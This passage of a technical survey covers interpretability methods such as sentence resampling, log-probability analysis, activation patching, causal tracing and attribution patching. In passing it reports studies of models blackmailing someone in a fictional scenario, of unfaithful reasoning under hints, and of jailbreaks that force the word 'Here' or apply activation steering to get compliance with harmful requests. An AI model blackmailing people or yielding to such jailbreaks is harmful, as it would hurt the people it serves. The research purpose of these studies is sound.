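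In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) traced how a hint affects a model's answer through its reasoning text, sentence by sentence, and they compare their method to activation patching. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model, multiple-choice questions with and without a professor's hint towards a wrong answer. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the probability of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they picked one reasoning text that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the text after its first sentence, its second and so on, placed each fragment after the question without the hint, and let the model finish 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often after longer fragments, and the increase was usually gradual. It also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint, which suggests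 that the hint made it less likely to reconsider.

Part of that increase comes from the choice of texts. A text that ends in answer B will tend to push the model towards B, whatever prompted it. Estimating how much the hint contributes would require transplanting a random sample of hinted texts and comparing them with a random sample of unhinted ones. The experiment is better evidence that the influence builds up over many sentences than it is of how large the influence is.

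*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tested the importance of individual reasoning steps in 100 examples, with and without a cue towards an answer. Without the cue, 58% of the responses contained at least one step that mattered to the outcome, compared with 15% with it. This is compatible with the cue working through the reasoning, because a cue that stays in the prompt can restore the answer after the investigator replaces any single step.

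An investigator might instead ablate the reasoning by removing it altogether, but the result depends heavily on how they do it. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) compared asking 36 models for the answer alone with forcing a direct answer by beginning it for the model and cutting it short after a few words. For the most accurate model, a commercial one with its reasoning mode off, reasoning improved accuracy by 2.7 points over the requested answers and by 16.0 points over the forced ones. Models that are only asked for a direct answer often reason in the visible answer anyway, and Ariel and colleagues found that 16 of 20 published comparisons had done nothing to prevent this. Customers can no longer switch reasoning off in flagship models, which makes a baseline without reasoning even harder to get.

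### Resampling the reasoning one sentence at a time

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) asked which sentences in a reasoning text determine the final answer. They used DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B on ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, which gave 20 texts with an average of 144 sentences each. They had the model continue from each sentence 100 times, which produced nearly 300,000 continuations in all.

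To measure the importance of a sentence $S$, they compared the final answers when the model had written $S$ with those when it had written something else at that point. The replacement often means the same as the original, so they kept only replacements $T$ whose meaning was sufficiently different, as judged by a model that turns sentences into vectors. The importance of $S$ is then

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T)\;\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\big]$$

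The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Sentences that set out a plan, or that express doubt and turn back, had the most influence, and sentences that carry out a calculation had less. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an immediate answer, ranks the calculations highest. The reason for the difference can be seen in a problem that asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model begins by multiplying five digits by four bits to get 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. Its thirteenth sentence sets out a plan to convert the number to decimal first, which eventually leads to 19. Resampling shows a large jump in accuracy at that sentence. Forcing an immediate answer doesn't show this jump, because the model hasn't done the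 calculation yet.

Resampling has an advantage over most internal interventions because it inserts text the model would plausibly have written at that point, while a handwritten sentence may be something it would never write. To test how much this matters, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences of doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning of models that were about to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other contexts had little effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences resampled from the same model at the same point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. The gap was smaller in the text next to the insertion, where 65% of handwritten sentences and 67% of resampled ones shifted the model's plan.

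The importance score still measures a sentence's total effect on the answer, including any effect through the text the model writes in between. A low score may also mean that the model compensated for the change, much as the backup heads in GPT-2 small take over from the Name Mover Heads. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes experiments that corrupt one step, cut the text there and make the model continue. In a model trained to reason, self-checking kept many of the errors from spreading. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't formally examine error correction. Their main results also come from ten problems and one model.

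Resampling has been called a black-box method because it needs no access to the model's internal states. But it requires restarting the model partway through its reasoning, which customers of the newest closed models can't do.

### What log probabilities add

Some APIs return the log probability of each token along with the text. If $z_a$ is the logit of token $a$, the softmax gives

$$\log p_a = z_a - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

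The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is the same for every token, so it cancels when one subtracts:

$$\log p_a - \log p_b = z_a - z_b$$

An outsider who can see the log probabilities of two tokens can subtract one from the other to get the same logit difference that a white-box investigator would read from inside the model. If the API returns −0.1 for "Paris" and −3.1 for "Rome", the logit difference is 3.0. A single log probability is harder to interpret, because the log probability of "Paris" can rise when its own logit rises or when the logits of other tokens fall.

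The method can't give an exact effect when a token is missing from the list. APIs return only the $k$ most probable tokens, often 20. Suppose the list for the Eiffel Tower prompt gives "Paris" a log probability of −0.1, ends at −9.0 and doesn't include "Rome". The log probability of "Rome" is then at most −9.0, and the logit difference is at least 8.9. If the Colosseum prompt gives −2.2 for "Paris" and −0.2 for "Rome", a difference of −2.0, the total effect is at least 10.9. If "Rome" is missing from both lists, the investigator has only two lower bounds and can't tell which prompt has the larger logit difference.

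When a token is missing from the list of log probabilities an API returns, researchers handle the gap in different ways. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, fill in the smallest value in the list. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, leave out any yes-or-no question for which one of the two answers is missing. That avoids inventing data, but the model is likely to be most certain on the questions they drop. A better solution is available if the API lets customers add a bias to a token's logit and returns log probabilities computed after that addition. Researchers can then use the bias to push the missing token into the list and subtract it afterwards. Carlini and colleagues used this method to recover part of OpenAI's models, but it no longer works there.

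A longer list of logits also reveals more than the answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked three models that process images whether a picture contained a certain object, then trained probes on the logits of the first word. The logits of "Yes" and "No" contained mainly information that affects the answer, such as how much noise had degraded the image. With more logits, the probes could also recover details nobody had asked about, and when the question was about a blue sphere, for example, they could often predict its size and whether it was metal or rubber. This shows that the information reaches the output, but it doesn't show that the model uses it to answer.

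If the model reasons before answering, even the log probability of the answer is conditional on the reasoning text sampled in that run. The investigator therefore has to repeat the run many times to average over different reasoning texts.

### The cost of sampled text

With text alone, the investigator has to estimate probabilities by counting. Suppose a change to the prompt raises the frequency of an answer from 50% to 52%. To detect this with a two-sided test at the 5% level and a power of 80% (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size), the number of samples needed per condition is

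$$n = \frac{(1.960 + 0.842)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.2500 + 0.2496)}{0.02^2} \approx 9{,}800$$

The values 1.960 and 0.842 are the normal distribution points for the 5% level and 80% power. The bracket adds the variances of a single sample under the two conditions. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small effects require very large samples. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes only about 385 samples per condition. Testing the two-point effect separately on 50 pairs of prompts requires 980,000 samples in total.

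If the model chooses between only two answers, a rise from 50% to 52% is a change of 0.08 in the logit difference. Log probabilities would show this with one request per prompt, apart from small variations between runs. *Thought Anchors* samples 100 continuations per sentence. By the same formula, samples of that size reliably detect only differences of about 20 points near 50%, so the averages over many sentences of one type are more reliable than the score of any single sentence.

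### Adding a bias to a logit

Some APIs let users add a bias to a token's logit, but this happens after the model has computed the logits, so it does not intervene on the model's internal computation. Adding $b$ to the logit of token $t$ multiplies the odds of that token against any other by $e^b$. If "Paris" leads "Rome" by 3.0, a bias of 3.0 on "Rome" makes the two equally likely. This result is predictable from the original logits, and no edit to the logits can show how the model computed them.

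Researchers can still use the bias to test how a word affects the rest of the output, because once the model has emitted "Rome", that word becomes part of the input for everything that follows. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) ran a similar test, but forced the word instead of adding a bias. They made models begin their replies to harmful requests with "Here". Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 3.8% of 572 such requests in normal use and with 92.8% after the forced word. They measured compliance crudely, by searching for certain phrases. The experiment shows that this model's refusals depend heavily on the first word of the reply, but it doesn't explain why the model normally chooses a different first word.

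### Studying an open model in place of a closed one

Researchers who can't patch a closed model might patch an open model that gives similar answers and hope the explanation carries over. Chlenski and colleagues at Meta tested part of this assumption on eleven Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini models. They had to leave out Claude and GPT-5 because those models return no log probabilities. The closed models they tested, such as GPT-4o, are much less capable than those of late 2026.

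Their main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question and model, they recorded the logit difference between "true" and "false". They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and called the resulting change in this difference the sentence's attribution. They measured agreement between two models by the squared correlation, $r^2$, which is 1 if one model's values are an exact linear function of the other's and 0 if the values have no linear relationship.

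| BoolQ questions | Agreement on answers | Agreement on attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The first row, a median over all pairs of models, suggests that models agree much more on the answer than on which sentences support it. The abstract of an earlier version of *Surrogate Fidelity* drew that conclusion without qualification. The second version added the other rows, which make the conclusion much weaker. Two competent models both give high values to true statements and low values to false ones, and that alone produces a strong correlation. Within one type of question, the gap between answer agreement and attribution agreement almost disappears. Among questions that both models answer correctly,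 it reverses, though keeping only correct answers narrows the range of values and so tends to lower their correlation. This leaves an attribution agreement of around 0.45, well above the 0.175 that Chlenski and colleagues got from shuffled data and well below the 0.913 or more that repeated measurements of the same model reached.

For some prompts, an open model can predict fairly well which sentence most influences a closed model's answer. In the third of prompts where a single sentence strongly supported Qwen 2.5-14B's answer, that sentence was also the most influential one for GPT-4o 82% of the time. Chance would give 29%, and picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question would give 63%. On the other two thirds of the prompts, the two models' most influential sentences matched 47% of the time.

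One model's attention patterns were a poor guide to how another model responds when a sentence is removed. Averaged over all heads and layers, the attention each sentence received was very similar across the open models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.904, but one model's attention predicted another model's attributions with an $r^2$ of only 0.002. The average mixes heads that determine the answer with heads that don't, so this result provides little evidence about specific claims, such as the claim that Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small attend to the indirect object.

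Deleting a sentence is an intervention on the input, and the attributions measure total effects, so none of these experiments compares circuits. The two models could agree perfectly on the attributions and still use different mechanisms.

### Can a prompt replace an internal intervention?

Researchers could also look for a prompt that puts the closed model into the state a patch would have created. Mishra and colleagues prove that in almost all cases no such prompt exists for a related intervention, activation steering. Steering adds a vector $v$ to the residual stream at some layer, at every token position. This vector is usually the difference between the model's average states on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests.

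The basic reason is simple. A model has a finite vocabulary and a finite context window, so all possible prompts together produce only a finite number of states. These are isolated points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a shifted state would have to land exactly on one of them. This isn't yet a proof, because $v$ comes from the same model and might be related to those points in some special way. The proof goes as follows:

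1. Take a steered prompt and an ordinary prompt, and a token position in each. Let $\tilde r(\Theta)$ be the steered state and $r'(\Theta)$ the ordinary one, as functions of the model's weights $\Theta$. Define $g(\Theta) = \lVert r'(\Theta) - \tilde r(\Theta) \rVert^2$, which is zero exactly when the states match.
2. The function $g$ is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. This requires the nonlinear function in the MLP blocks to be real-analytic too. GELU, the one in GPT-2, qualifies, but the simpler ReLU does not.
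3. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution fall into such a set with probability zero. It is therefore enough to find a single choice of weights for which $g$ is positive.
4. Mishra and colleagues construct such weights. If the two positions differ, they make every layer do nothing, set the token embeddings to zero and give the two positions linearly independent vectors. The states can then match only if all prompts in one contrast set have one particular length and all prompts in the other set have another. If the positions are the same but the current tokens differ, they use perpendicular token embeddings. If only an earlier token differs, they build an attention head that reads it.
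5. A finite number of sets of volume zero still has volume zero, so the result holds for all prompts at once. To extend it from random weights to trained ones, they rely on a theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues that covers any finite number of gradient descent steps.

The construction needs at least two prompts in each contrast set, with varying lengths within the set. Mishra and colleagues also assume that no position has the same token in every prompt in a set. Taken literally, this assumption fails for chat models, whose prompts all start with the same marker. The gap can probably be fixed, at least when the current tokens differ, because the construction for that case fails only if every prompt in one set ends in one of the two tokens and every prompt in the other set ends in the other token.

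Activation patching, unlike steering, inserts a state that comes from a real prompt. But Nikolaou and colleagues also showed that two different prompts almost never produce the same state, so a state in the residual stream identifies the text up to its position. A patched run usually contains states from two prompts, and no single prompt can produce both.

The theorem concerns exact matches, so its practical importance is less clear. A prompt that produced a state within a billionth of the steered one would count as a failure, although the model would almost certainly behave the same way. The theorem also ignores the rounding that real computers do. Mishra and colleagues do not establish how close a prompt can get to the steered state.

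Their experiments suggest that the distance is often large, at least in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. They tried to recover prompts from internal states by testing every token in the vocabulary at each position. This recovered the original prompt from ordinary states but failed at the first token for steered ones. The search could only find prompts as long as the original, so they also tried longer prompts with up to 64 examples of the model answering harmful requests. With enough examples, the model stopped refusing, but its internal states moved further from the steered ones.

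A prompt can reproduce a behaviour without reproducing the internal state behind it, so getting the same output from a prompt doesn't repeat the internal experiment. Eliciting a behaviour by intervening inside the model also doesn't guarantee that text alone will elicit it. One version of Llama-3-8B, trained to resist internal manipulation, complied with none of the harmful requests after being forced to output "Here", but with 91% of them under steering. An evaluator with white-box access would have found a weakness that this text attack missed.

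### Which conclusions closed models allow

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) sort research goals by whether a closed model can serve them. They use "closed model" to mean a system that takes in text and returns text.

| Goal | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
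| Generate solutions that one can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate a model | Only in principle | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes |

"Only in principle" means that the developer would first have to remove certain obstacles. One is versioning, because a name such as ChatGPT can refer to different systems in different months, and developers retire old versions. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023. For input interventions, researchers can partly solve this problem by interleaving the two prompts in random order over the same few hours, so that an update affects both conditions about equally and doesn't create a false difference between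 them. It may still be impossible to repeat the experiment a year later.

Michaelov and colleagues call the second obstacle the credit assignment problem. A closed product may add a hidden system prompt, filter the output, search the web or use more than one model, and the customer can't separate these parts. If changing one word in a request leads to a refusal, the cause may be the language model or a filter after it. The experiment still identifies a total effect, but on the whole product, so it is risky to treat a difference between two companies' products as a difference between their language models.

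Having access only to prompts and outputs limits even simple evaluations, a problem called information restriction. Suppose that in a story, someone who forgot her pillow stuffs an old sweater to use instead. To test whether a model knows what is physically possible, one would compare the probabilities it gives to "leaves", which is unusual but would work, and "water", which wouldn't. The output may not allow this comparison, because the most likely continuation may be neither word. Asking the model which word is more plausible is a different task, which favours models with more training in answering questions.

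Their verdict on evaluation seems too strict for short-term comparisons on a single product, where random ordering deals with most of the versioning problem, but it is hard to dispute for mechanisms. Without any of these repairs, closed models support only the conclusions that one verified output can establish. A correct proof from a closed model stays correct after the company retires the model, and if the model gives one user dangerous instructions, that establishes that the product could do so.

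## What do the choice of layer and token position let a patch show?

In a decoder-only model, the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$ depends only on the states after layer $l-1$ at positions 1 to $i$. A patch after layer $l$ at position $t$ can therefore change only the states in later layers, at position $t$ and after. On a 15-token prompt in GPT-2 small, which has 180 residual-stream states, a patch after layer 4 at position 10 can change 48 states besides the patched one (8 layers at 6 positions). The other 131 stay the same.

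Some results of a patching sweep follow from this rule alone. After the last layer, only a patch at the last position can change the next-token prediction, because the model computes that prediction from the state there. A patch before the first token that differs between the prompts has no effect, because both runs have identical states up to that point.

Full recovery can be equally predictable. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, sweeps the residual stream of GPT-2 small on two IOI prompts that differ only in whether John or Mary gives the bag away. Restoring that name at the input turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, so it must restore the answer. Restoring the last position after the last layer must do so too. The patches between these two points are more informative, because they show that the effect moves directly from the name to the last token around layers 7 and 8.

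### Replacing every position at once

Suppose an investigator replaces the residual stream at every position after layer $l$. The later layers compute the logits from these states and from nothing else:

$$\text{logits} = F_l(h_1^{l}, h_2^{l}, \dots, h_T^{l})$$

If all $T$ inputs come from the clean run, the logits are those of the clean run, and the recovery score is exactly 1. This holds at every layer, even for an untrained network with random weights, as long as the two prompts give different readouts. The score is therefore not evidence about how the model works, but it is a good test of the code, since a score other than 1 (apart from rounding) means that the patch was applied in the wrong place.

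The guarantee also covers some patches that look more selective. In Nanda's example, all states before the changed name are identical in both runs, so replacing the stream from that name to the end of the prompt has the same effect as replacing all of it.

If the investigator patches only some of the positions that differ, the others stay corrupted, and later attention heads can still read them. This makes the experiment informative, but it also makes a low score harder to interpret. Patching a position that carries the relevant information may still fail to restore the answer, because the model also reads a corrupted copy elsewhere.

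### Where does the model look up a fact?

A sweep over layers and positions can leave two quite different mechanisms standing. Suppose a 12-layer model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and that the landmark's identity is available at the last token of its name from the first layer on. Two hypotheses about the rest are:

- **Lookup first.** The MLP block in layer 4 looks up the city at the landmark's last token. An attention head in layer 6 then copies the city to the last token of the prompt.
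- **Move first.** An attention head in layer 6 copies the landmark's identity to the last token of the prompt. The MLP block in layer 8 then looks up the city there.

The table shows what the model would answer on the Colosseum prompt with one state from the Eiffel Tower run.

| State from the Eiffel Tower run | Lookup first | Move first |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at the landmark, after any of layers 1–5 | Paris | Paris |
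| Residual stream at the landmark, after any of layers 6–12 | Rome | Rome |
| Residual stream at the last token, after any of layers 1–5 | Rome | Rome |
| Residual stream at the last token, after any of layers 6–12 | Paris | Paris |
| MLP output at the landmark, layer 4 | Paris | Rome |
| MLP output at the last token, layer 8 | Rome | Paris |

The hypotheses predict the same result for every residual-stream patch, so even a complete sweep of the residual stream cannot distinguish them. Patching the whole stream at a position copies everything earlier layers have written there. This restores the answer whether the state contains the city or only the landmark from which a later layer can work out the city. An MLP output contains only what one block adds, so patching it shows where the lookup takes place.

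Real MLP blocks have more than one function, so the separation is less clean. Even if the model moves the landmark information first, an early MLP block might combine "Eiffel" and "Tower" into a representation of the landmark. Patching that block's output could then restore "Paris" even though the output doesn't encode the city.

Nanda describes the same ambiguity in the IOI task. The usual account is that GPT-2 small detects the repeated name at its second occurrence and moves the result to the last token. But a model could also move the name itself and check for repetition at the last token. The residual-stream sweep would look the same in both cases because it shows only where the information is.

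### What partial access can decide

An investigator who can patch the residual stream after only one layer can learn which positions hold the relevant difference at that depth. In the 12-layer example, patching only after layer 5 would show the difference at the landmark, while patching only after layer 7 would show it at the last token. An investigator limited to layer 7 might conclude that the whole computation happens at the last token, although under the lookup-first hypothesis the model had already retrieved the city three layers earlier, at another position.

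With access to the last position at every layer, researchers can find the layer at which the information that determines the answer arrives there. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) did this with multiple-choice questions in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*. They ran the same question with the correct option labelled A and then B, and put the last-position state from the second run into the first. In Olmo 7B Instruct, a 32-layer model, patches in the early layers left the answer at A. Patching layer 24 switched it to B, as did patching later layers, so the later layers apparently carry the choice forward.

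Patching the last position's residual stream cannot show where that choice came from. The model may have matched the correct option to its letter at an earlier position and copied the letter to the last one, or it may have copied the information needed for the match and done the matching at the last position. When Wiegreffe and colleagues patched attention and MLP outputs separately, they traced the switch mainly to attention. This shows that the information comes from other positions, but not what form it arrives in.

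An investigator with access to two adjacent residual states at the same position can subtract one from the other to find what the layer added, which is the sum of its attention and MLP outputs. The investigator can compute this sum in both runs and replace only the layer's addition. In the example, doing so for layer 4 at the landmark would restore "Paris" under the lookup-first hypothesis and leave "Rome" under the other hypothesis. The subtraction can't separate the attention output from the MLP output. If one layer at the last token supplies the answer, its attention block may have copied the answer from another position, or its MLP block may have computed it at the last token.

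### Causal tracing of facts

The best-known sweep of this kind is causal tracing, a noise-based procedure that Meng and colleagues used to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Across 1,000 facts, the probability of the correct answer averaged 27.0% on clean prompts and 8.5% when they added noise to the subject's name.

Restoring clean states one at a time had the strongest effects in two regions. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, where full recovery is certain at the very end. The other was the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, where the architecture doesn't guarantee any effect. The effect there peaked at 8.7 points, at layer 15.

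Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention block had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten consecutive blocks at a time. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP blocks and 1.6 points for attention blocks. The MLP window with the largest effect was centred on layer 17 but covered layers 13 to 22, so the peak can't be attributed to layer 17 alone.

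In a test that bears on the two hypotheses above, they restored the clean state at the subject's last token but kept that token's MLP outputs in all later layers at their corrupted values. If the model moves the subject's identity first, these MLP outputs shouldn't matter. But restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring higher layers helped almost as much as before. Freezing the attention blocks instead did not have this effect. The MLP blocks in the middle layers therefore add something the model needs before it moves the information on.

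This is good evidence against the simple move-first account. It is weaker evidence that the blocks look up the fact, because they may instead be working out which entity a multi-token name refers to. Some cases also don't fit the pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not the last one, and for "Mitsubishi Electric", "Electric" didn't matter.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

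Meng and colleagues took their results to mean that the MLP blocks in the middle layers store facts. To test this, they developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes the weights of one MLP block so that the model gives a new answer about a subject. ROME works well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the model stores facts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing effects and editing success correlate for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers, then used ROME at the same layers to insert a false answer, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved.

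The size of the tracing effect at a layer hardly predicted how well edits worked there, though it should if tracing finds the best place to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

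The 94.7% needs careful interpretation because ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. ROME writes the new fact at the subject's last token, and nothing after the last layer can carry it from there to the end of the prompt. Edits in that layer would therefore fail wherever the model stores the fact, and these failures probably account for much of the variance.

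But this ceiling effect can't explain the whole result. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most when they edited the model to give the right answer on a noised prompt, a task they had designed to resemble tracing.

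The experiments refute the idea that one should edit a fact at the layer where tracing finds its largest effect. A successful edit is also weak evidence for a tracing result, since an edit at layer 6 works even for facts whose tracing effect peaks at layers 16 to 20.

Tracing tests which states carry the information when the model recalls a fact, while editing tests where new weights can override it, so the editing results don't refute the tracing results. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit at one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. Hase and colleagues also draw this distinction, and they credit tracing with revealing the role of the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

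### Patches that persist through generated text

The experiments so far measure the next token, but a patch can affect everything the model writes afterwards. During generation, the software usually stores the keys and values of earlier positions to avoid recomputing them for each new token. A patch in the prompt changes these stored keys and values in all later layers, and every new token attends to them, so the effect of a single patch lasts for the whole answer.

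If the software doesn't store keys and values, it reruns the full text for every new token, and the patch is lost unless the investigator reapplies it each time. Patching the newest position at every step is a different experiment, because it changes a new state each time. Investigators who report on a patched generation therefore have to say whether they applied the patch once, reapplied it at the same position, or patched the newest position at every step.

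A patch can also affect later text through the words the model generates. If the patch changes "Rome" to "Paris" in the output, the next sentence may change because "Paris" is now in the context, even if the stored states no longer have any effect. To separate the two routes, one can feed the same words to the patched and unpatched runs and compare the probabilities of what follows. Any difference then comes from the stored states. Without this control, the texts soon diverge, and the same position holds different words in the two runs.

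Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, swept a model over several steps of this kind. They studied CODI, a method that trains a model to reason in vectors instead of words. Their version is a small transformer with three layers. After a marker that starts the reasoning, it produces six vectors, one per step, and then gives its answer. The task is to compute

$$s_2 = x_1 x_2 + 1, \qquad s_3 = s_2 x_3 + 1 \pmod{50}$$

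With inputs 6, 9 and 4, for example, $s_2$ is 5 (the remainder of 55) and the answer $s_3$ is 21.

When they changed $x_2$, restoring a clean state at the start marker after the second layer recovered the model's correct answers in 100% of cases. Restoring the first reasoning step recovered about 80%, restoring the second recovered about 70% in the earlier layers, and restoring later steps recovered 0%. When they changed $x_3$ instead, restoring a reasoning step never helped, but restoring the answer position after the second layer recovered 100%. The model apparently computes $s_2$ during the reasoning and reads $x_3$ directly when it answers.

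Liang and Pan conclude that the important computation happens early in the reasoning. But the zero effects of patching later steps don't show that those steps are unused. In another experiment, blocking the answer position from reading the markers and all the reasoning steps reduced accuracy to 3.8%. Unblocking any one of the first four steps alone recovered most of the accuracy, even though patching the third or fourth had no effect. A patch at the third step probably fails because the answer position still reads corrupted versions of the first two.

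The start marker shows the opposite pattern. Patching it restored everything, but leaving it as the only readable source did not. The patch works because all six reasoning steps come after the marker and recompute from the clean state. The study covers a very small model trained on one task, so its mechanism may not carry over to large reasoning models, but the lesson about how to interpret a sweep should still apply.

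### The cost of a full sweep

Covering every site takes an enormous number of runs in a large model. With 80 layers, 64 heads per layer and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, patching one head at one position at a time requires

$$80 \times 64 \times 1{,}000 = 5{,}120{,}000$$

runs for a single pair of prompts. At a tenth of a second each, they would take about six days, and 100 pairs of prompts would take more than a year and a half. Neurons are far worse. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that Chinchilla 70B, a model from Google DeepMind, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a 1,024-token prompt.

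To save runs, one can first patch each head at all positions together, which takes 5,120 runs, and then test only the most important heads position by position. With 20 such heads, the total is about 25,000 runs. This shortcut can miss a head whose effects at different positions cancel out.

### Attribution patching

The usual alternative is to estimate the effects instead of measuring them. Nanda's attribution patching treats the readout as if it changed in a straight line as the state moves from its old value to its new one. If $a$ is the state in the run to be patched, $a'$ the state from the other run and $Y$ the readout, the estimate is

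$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial a}$$

with the gradient taken at $a$. Suppose $a = (1, 2)$, $a' = (3, 1)$ and the gradient is $(0.5, -0.2)$. The change in the state is $(2, -1)$, and the estimated effect is $2 \times 0.5 + (-1) \times (-0.2) = 1.2$.

The method is fast because a single backward pass gives the gradient at every site. The investigator runs the model forward on both prompts and backward on one, which takes about as much compute as four forward passes. Patching each of the 5.12 million sites above would take more than a million times as much.

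It requires access to gradients, which evaluators at AL2, the grey-box level, wouldn't have, so they couldn't even estimate the effects of patches they aren't allowed to make.

Nanda found that the estimates for GPT-2 small were good for head outputs but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP block. A linear approximation is reasonable for a small change, but replacing the whole stream is a large change.

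Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which the method misses important components. The first occurs when attention is saturated, meaning that a head already gives almost all its weight to one position. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions whose scores differ by $s = 6$. The first position then gets a weight of $1/(1+e^{-6}) = 0.998$. If a patch lowers $s$ to −2, the weight falls to 0.119, a change of −0.878. But the slope at $s = 6$ is only 0.0025, so the straight-line estimate of the change is $-8 \times 0.0025 = -0.02$. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

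The second problem arises when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 5.0 and the indirect effect is −4.5, the true total is 0.5, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 11% makes the estimated total nearly zero. One way to catch such cases is to compute the estimate once per layer, each time ignoring the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values.

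They then patch the components with the largest estimates to check them. This removes false positives but can't find components the estimates missed, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to bound how large a missed effect could be.

### How large are the errors?

The errors vary widely by task. Zhang and Wang (2026) compared estimates with real patches for 14 combinations of model and task in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and divided it by the range of true effects. The result varied from 7% for Gemma-2-2B on a task about comparing years to 69% for Pythia-410M on factual statements.

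Errors of this size can change which components are included in a circuit. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching underestimated the effect of head 11 in layer 4, one of the Previous Token Heads in the IOI circuit, by a factor of 4.4. The head ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to a patch. They correct for this with the next term of the Taylor series:

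$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = \delta \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial a} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a$$

The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the readout and describes how the gradient changes. Calculating the new term takes an extra backward pass and doesn't require writing out $H$. A new term that is large relative to the first estimate is a warning sign. For the underestimated head, the ratio was 1.32, well above the suggested threshold of 0.3. The correction moved that head from 27th to 12th place.

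On the IOI task in GPT-2, the correction reduced the error from 18% to 12%, and to 3% when Zhang and Wang split the patch into five smaller steps. In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, but five steps brought it down to 18%. On all five factual tests, the error stayed above 30% even with five steps, so attribution patching is a poor substitute for real patches in studies of factual recall, the setting that causal tracing popularized.

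Patching a few components can improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that many errors on one prompt have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components, take the median error, and add it to the estimates for the unpatched components. On Gemma-2-9B, this left 17 to 26% less error than using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates.

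Each component's error also tends to recur across prompts of the same task. Zhang and colleagues learned these errors from earlier prompts and used them to reduce the error in estimated average effects on factual prompts by 75 to 79%. This makes the method more promising for finding components that matter across a task than for explaining the answer to one prompt. Even perfect estimates would only reproduce single-site patching, which has its own difficulties when components interact.

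### Adding up scores across positions

Automated searches for circuits often use attribution patching, and many add up a component's scores over all token positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) show in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that this distorts the result in two ways. They score edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another.

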